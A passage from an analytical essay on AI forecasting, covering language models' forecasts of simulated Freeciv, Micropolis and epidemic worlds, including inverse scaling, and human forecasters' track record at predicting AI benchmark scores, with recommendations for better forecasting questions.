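In Micropolis, every model overestimated rare events, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% for events whose average probability was 1.5%. Some of this overestimation comes from how the researchers ask the questions. In a test with eight models, the average penalty was 0.241 bits with one question per prompt and 0.100 bits with fifty. When asked one question at a time, GPT-5 Mini answered nearly a quarter of the questions with exactly 0.65, a number from the example in the instructions.

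On conditional questions, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Forecasts moved by 18 percentage points on average, while the true probabilities moved by about 7. As a result, learning a fact didn't improve the average score. Models did worst when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as when they learned that a civilisation had lost three cities and were asked how many it would have later. Asking again without a new fact moved forecasts by only 3 points, so repeating the question didn't cause the large shifts. These results fit Alexander's report that models were weak at conditional questions.

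### When more capable models forecast worse

In May 2026, the same researchers had reported inverse scaling, which means that more capable models do worse, in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). They used an early set of Freeciv questions with numerical answers. The correlation between accuracy and ECI was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

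The researchers attributed the enormous penalties to fast growth that suddenly stopped. More capable models raised their upper estimates to follow the growth but barely changed their lower estimates. When the growth stopped, the upper estimates were far too high.

Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics and gave AI models the first 60 days of each as an unlabeled list of numbers. A public-health measure later cut transmission. More capable models tended to forecast less accurately, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the researchers replaced the accelerating growth with a straight line but kept the sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61, so the drop alone doesn't make more capable models less accurate.

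The same thing happened with real data on Covid-19 cases in 60 countries (−0.54), American house prices after 2005 (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59). The researchers chose these examples because they knew the growth had broken, so the results can't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

The researchers therefore added 1,339 American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, without selecting them by how they ended. The correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. The sample was still slightly unusual because, according to the November paper, the researchers used each season's full record to pick a starting point before its peak, so growth was always going to end. They found no inverse scaling for influenza, which grew less explosively.

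A comparison of four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests that both size and training contribute to the poor forecasts. On the collapsing epidemics, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the versions trained further to follow instructions did worse than the originals. This further training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

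A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. When asked directly, models identified the hyperinflation crises in 46 of 48 tests. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned in its reasoning that currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

Yes/no questions can hide this failure. Merrill and colleagues turned some of the Freeciv distributions into yes/no forecasts of whether a value would be above the median outcome. The correlation between model capability and performance was +0.50 on these forecasts, but −0.51 when the same distributions were scored with CRPS. A yes/no forecast can't score worse than 1, however absurd the predicted value behind it. ForecastBench has only yes/no questions, so it would miss the problem. This is a good reason for FRI to add the quantile questions it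 has promised.

### Upper estimates too high or too low?

In November, Lee and colleagues reported upper estimates that were too low, which looks like the opposite mistake. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In Freeciv, 56% of outcomes exceeded it 150 turns ahead, and for measles, 82% did at 20 weeks. The measles data appear to be the same 1,339 seasons as in the May paper. The November paper doesn't cite that paper, although all three of its authors worked on both.

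Both results can be true, because the November figures count how often outcomes exceed the estimates, while CRPS also depends on how far off the estimates are. Suppose ten outbreaks all reach 300 cases. One model gives 200 as its 90th percentile every time, so all ten estimates are too low and its average penalty is 90. A second model gives 200 six times, 350 three times and 20,000 once. Only six of its estimates are too low, which is closer to the ideal of one in ten, but the estimate of 20,000 has a penalty of 1,970 and raises the model's average to about 253.

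An appendix to the May paper shows this pattern. About 90% of outcomes should have fallen below the models' 90th percentiles, but only 61% did in Freeciv at the longest range and 21% for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90% by raising estimates that were usually too low, but they sometimes raised them so far that their average score got worse.

Tests with labelled data also fit this explanation. In May, telling models that the measles numbers described a communicable disease changed the correlation with capability from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. In November, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 92% of the time with the label, compared with 86% without it. The label may have made the models more cautious, leading to fewer huge overestimates but more slight underestimates.

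This doesn't explain why capability hurt long-range Freeciv forecasts in May but helped in November. In November, the correlation for number questions was 0.59 and positive at every range. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Apparently 11, with one continuation each | 8, with 1,000 continuations each |
| Quantities | Treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and score | Mostly counts that can't fall (240 of 300 questions) |
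| Longest range | 210 turns | 150 turns |
| Scoring | CRPS against one outcome | Excess CRPS against the replays, scaled by quantity |
| Models | 28, with ECI from 114 to 155 | 24, with ECI from 131 to 162 |
| Reasoning | Each model's default | Lowest setting, where adjustable |

The choice of quantities is probably the most important difference. In May, inverse scaling at the longest range was strongest for treasury (−0.46), while more capable models still did better on technologies (+0.22) and score (+0.12). The November version has no number questions about treasuries, and most of its questions concern totals that never collapse, such as technologies known or cities captured.

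The shorter range can't be the whole explanation, because the May correlation was already −0.36 at 150 turns. Scaling the scores probably doesn't fully explain the difference either, since the May result for the four quantities that could fall stayed negative after scaling (−0.49). The reasoning settings may have mattered. Inverse scaling was stronger in May among the 11 Freeciv models that used reasoning by default (−0.56), but it also appeared in the measles forecasts, which nearly all the models made at minimal reasoning settings.

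The May Freeciv result could also be partly due to luck. Its confidence interval accounts for variation in the choice of models but not in the choice of games, and an unusual war in two or three of the 11 games could have affected many answers at once.

The epidemic results also changed sign, from −0.62 in May to +0.75 in November when there was no vaccine, probably because the November models had more information. The May models were given unexplained numbers, with nothing to indicate that a public-health measure was coming. The November models were given the population size and the infection rate, so they could calculate when the disease would run out of people to infect. Context also helped in May, when naming the country and start date changed the Covid-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but naming the hyperinflation episodes didn't help.

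The two papers' findings therefore agree on where upper estimates usually fall. Their conclusions about capability differ, probably because they used different questions. FRI could check this explanation cheaply, since the November replays already record each civilisation's treasury up to turn 210, and putting all the ordinary Freeciv questions to all 24 models cost $26.

### From the game to the world

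ForecastBench-Sim ranks models much as FutureEval and Prophet Arena do, which suggests that some of the skill it measures carries over to real events. But its correlation with ForecastBench, FRI's own real-world benchmark, is only 0.37. Most of the newest models had no ForecastBench score, so that comparison covers a narrower range of ability. The narrower range can't explain all of the difference, because on the 14 models with both FutureEval and ForecastBench scores, the simulation's correlation was 0.85 with FutureEval and 0.46 with ForecastBench.

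Much of the agreement may exist because better models are better at most things. After adjusting for ECI, Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 with FutureEval, 0.67 with Prophet Arena and −0.25 with ForecastBench. The samples are small, and none of the three correlations is clearly different from zero. These results don't establish whether the simulations measure a separate forecasting skill.

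Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, which tested 11 models on 475 Freeciv worlds. The models' overall scores tracked real-world forecasting leaderboards more closely than they tracked an index of general ability. However, the models overreacted to interventions. In the main setting, nine of the 11 predicted the size of an intervention's effect less accurately than if they had assumed no effect, and models changed their forecasts as much after a meaningless edit as after a real one.

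Both benchmarks use Freeciv, so they could share its quirks. Li and colleagues had to change the game's computer players because several personality traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended. ForecastBench-Sim uses the game's own computer players, so some of its questions about war and peace may depend on quirks that have no real-world equivalent.

Familiarity with a particular game also matters. Lee and colleagues gave the models 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works. Models that knew more about the game made better forecasts on ordinary yes/no questions, even after adjusting for general ability (0.59). Game-specific knowledge, such as how often a monster attacks the simulated city, won't help with forecasting real events such as elections. The quiz is imperfect because Claude Fable drafted it and then got the highest score.

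There is also no useful human baseline yet. In the June pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about two games, and their combined forecast was about as accurate as one that spread the probability evenly over the possible answers. A panel of superforecasters might do much better, but nobody has tested one on these games.

The measles results modestly support using simulations, because they show that an error found in a game can also occur with real data. Lee and colleagues suggest also training models on simulated worlds, which can supply unlimited questions with known probabilities. They haven't yet tested whether this training would carry over to real-world forecasting. If a model did better on new ForecastBench questions after training on Freeciv, that would be stronger evidence than a correlation between leaderboards.

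## Forecasting how models will score on other benchmarks

Three years before the ForecastBench paper, Steinhardt's lab worked with the forecasting organisation Hypermind on the reverse task, in which people predict how well models will do on tests. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on Steinhardt's blog Bounded Regret, introduced six questions that the lab had commissioned from Hypermind. Two asked about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. Each of the other four asked for the best score any system would have reached on a particular benchmark by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

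### The Hypermind contest

The lab chose the benchmarks, including two that its members had helped create, and Steinhardt agreed to settle doubtful results on one of them, MATH. Hypermind supplied the website and the forecasters, though anyone could enter. The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 per question. Of that total, $3,000 was for the 2022 results and $12,000 for the 2025 results. Steinhardt later wrote that Open Philanthropy had paid for the forecasts and that, without its involvement, the lab would probably have gone to Good Judgment instead.

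| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for high-school students | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising small pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

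Forecasters had thought the MATH and MMLU results extremely unlikely. Steinhardt admitted that his own forecasts would probably have been worse. In 2021 the forecasters' prediction of 52% on MATH by 2025 amazed him, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

The MATH result also depended on a coincidence. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The record before that seems to have been about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters' longer-range predictions were also too low. They expected 21% by June 2023, and the result was 69.6%.

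Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Someone who expected a score near 13% but saw a small chance of a breakthrough couldn't record both beliefs properly. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result within his range. On MATH, he hadn't reached the limit and thought the result would very probably have surprised him anyway.

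Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, which they made using software without this restriction. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. So the website's restriction can explain some of the overconfidence, but not why forecasters expected such slow progress on MATH.

### The second year

*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes how Steinhardt and the research group spent an hour in July 2022 forecasting the scores for June 2023. The best MATH score had been rising by about 2.9 percentage points a month, which would take it to 85% in another year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so the group guessed that the MATH score would rise at 60% of that pace and reach 71%.

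The group also listed improvements researchers could still make, such as better ways to choose among a model's many attempted answers. This approach also gave 71%, assuming somebody seriously tried to improve the score. After allowing for a 12% chance of no major progress and moving a little towards the Metaculus crowd's forecast, Steinhardt settled on 73%.

For MMLU, the group noticed that two existing models were good at different subjects. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Combining their strengths would add

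(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

for a total of 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for the following year was only 72.5%.

| | Hypermind | Metaculus | Steinhardt | Result in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 74% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | Close to Steinhardt's | 82% | 86.4% |

According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again gave the MMLU result almost no chance.

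Steinhardt's forecasts are encouraging because they took an hour's work and used information anyone could look up. But they covered only two questions, and Steinhardt was also the judge for MATH, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, included questions about AI benchmarks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

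| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying these probabilities, as if the four results were unrelated, gives about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening based on the superforecasters' estimates, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. These figures exaggerate how badly both groups did, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. Someone who saw a 10% chance of a general surge in AI, and expected all four results if it came but not otherwise, would have given each result about a 10% chance and all four together about the same. The experts did better than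 the superforecasters on every question, but they also thought the olympiad result was unlikely.

Steinhardt suggests that part of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about Minerva in time. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. One participant in both this tournament and the Hypermind contest had seen GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and chose not to answer the question.

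Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect optimism about their own field rather than a better understanding of it.

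### A survey that came close

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores much better in a survey that AI Digest ran at the start of 2025. Its 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts for the end of the year.

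| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
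| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Respondents' 80% ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average, very close to the ideal 80%. This doesn't prove that respondents were well calibrated, because there were only five results and a faster or slower year for AI could have moved them all. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

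Optimism about AI doesn't seem to explain this success, since people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. The short horizon and the recent scores supplied with the questions may have helped more. Some respondents' Cybench forecasts were wrong because they guessed that companies wouldn't publish high scores, for fear of drawing attention to their models' hacking ability.

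The same people underestimated the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the real figure, which is at the high end of the growth many respondents expected, would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

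### FRI's expert panel and the surge of 2026

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel lets researchers see how forecasts change as new models come out. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous mathematical problems each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. This doesn't contradict the 60% forecast, but Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for an achievement of this kind was about 2054.

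Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best AI score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of any group on the panel. AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

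If both surveys asked about the same set of FrontierMath problems, the AI Digest respondents expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026. People who answered an online survey for fun therefore beat most of a carefully chosen panel on this question, though they may have been lucky.

The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 went out of date even faster. They concerned the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On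 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Todd had forecast six hours and in October still thought that was about right.

In that survey, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. They thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

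### Why the forecasts were too low

One mistake is to extend past scores in a straight line. Todd points out that, when progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The reason is clearer when progress is measured by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that scores 5% gets one answer right for every 19 it gets wrong. If that ratio doubles every six months, the model's score rises to about 10% after six months and about 46% after two years.

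| Time | Score if the ratio keeps doubling | Score if the first year's gain repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| After 1 year | 17% | 17% |
| After 2 years | 46% | 30% |
| After 3 years | 77% | 42% |

A forecaster who repeats the first year's gain will be 35 points too low after three years, even though the rate of improvement has not changed. The error is largest for tests that start with very low scores, and researchers prefer such tests because they leave room for progress. Near 100%, a straight-line forecast is too high instead and soon exceeds 100%.

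Todd's other explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether this would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the new trend continued. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes and was making more accurate forecasts.

Minerva was a sudden jump, and superforecasters may also have learned from past questions to distrust predictions of sudden jumps. That distrust is usually right. In FRI's tournament, for example, many questions involved unlikely events or slow changes, which is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat a method that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend.

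Forecasters haven't always been too cautious about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress. Forecasters were also too optimistic about CIFAR-10 in 2022 and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The big underestimates mostly concern language models' scores on mathematics, programming and exam questions since 2022, along with AI companies' revenue. Raising every AI forecast by the same amount to correct for these underestimates would be risky.

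### Setting better questions

A forecasting question needs to specify the benchmark's version and who runs the test, as well as its name. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the AI Digest survey, and about a tenth of the tasks use live information from the web. For FrontierMath, the survey gave OpenAI's own result for o3, about 24%, as the starting score but used Epoch AI's tests to resolve the question. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Forecasters who predicted the final FrontierMath score almost exactly had therefore underestimated the improvement on Epoch AI's tests.

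Which scores count also depends on the rules about what a model may use. The paper behind the 2023 MATH record of 69.6% included a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it didn't count because the researchers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, another team reached 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. The main text of the Metaculus question didn't rule this out, but one of the dataset's creators said that a comment below the question had banned calculators in early 2022. Steinhardt had listed calculators as a possible source of progress when he forecast the 2023 score.

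A machine-learning lab could prevent many of these disputes by saving a copy of the test and running the leading models itself on the resolution date. The result would then depend less on when companies publish and what they choose to reveal. This approach would leave out unreleased models, so the question writers would have to specify that only public models count.

The forecasting partner should ask for a full probability distribution over possible scores, and its website should accept distributions with two peaks. A forecaster in 2021 might have wanted to put most of the probability on a MATH score near 13% and the rest near 50%. A median alone would hide the possibility of the higher score, which is often what matters most to people preparing for sudden progress.

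It also makes sense to recruit both AI experts and generalist forecasters, publish their forecasts separately as well as together, and give everyone the same recent results to start from. In FRI's tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, a bigger gain than choosing the better of the two groups would have given. The record is still too short to say how much weight each group should get. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and they recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones.

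Benchmark questions have measurable answers, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asks its panel about broader progress, sometimes by having panellists predict what the panel will later conclude. A panellist's prediction of other people's opinions may differ from their own view of what will happen. FRI revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented one such question, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

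People can forecast a benchmark score correctly and still not know what it means. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and rarely require working on several things at once, unlike real AI research. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with FRI that addressed this problem. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. The group was too small to give reliable averages, but METR mainly wanted to find out where informed people disagree about what its test results imply.
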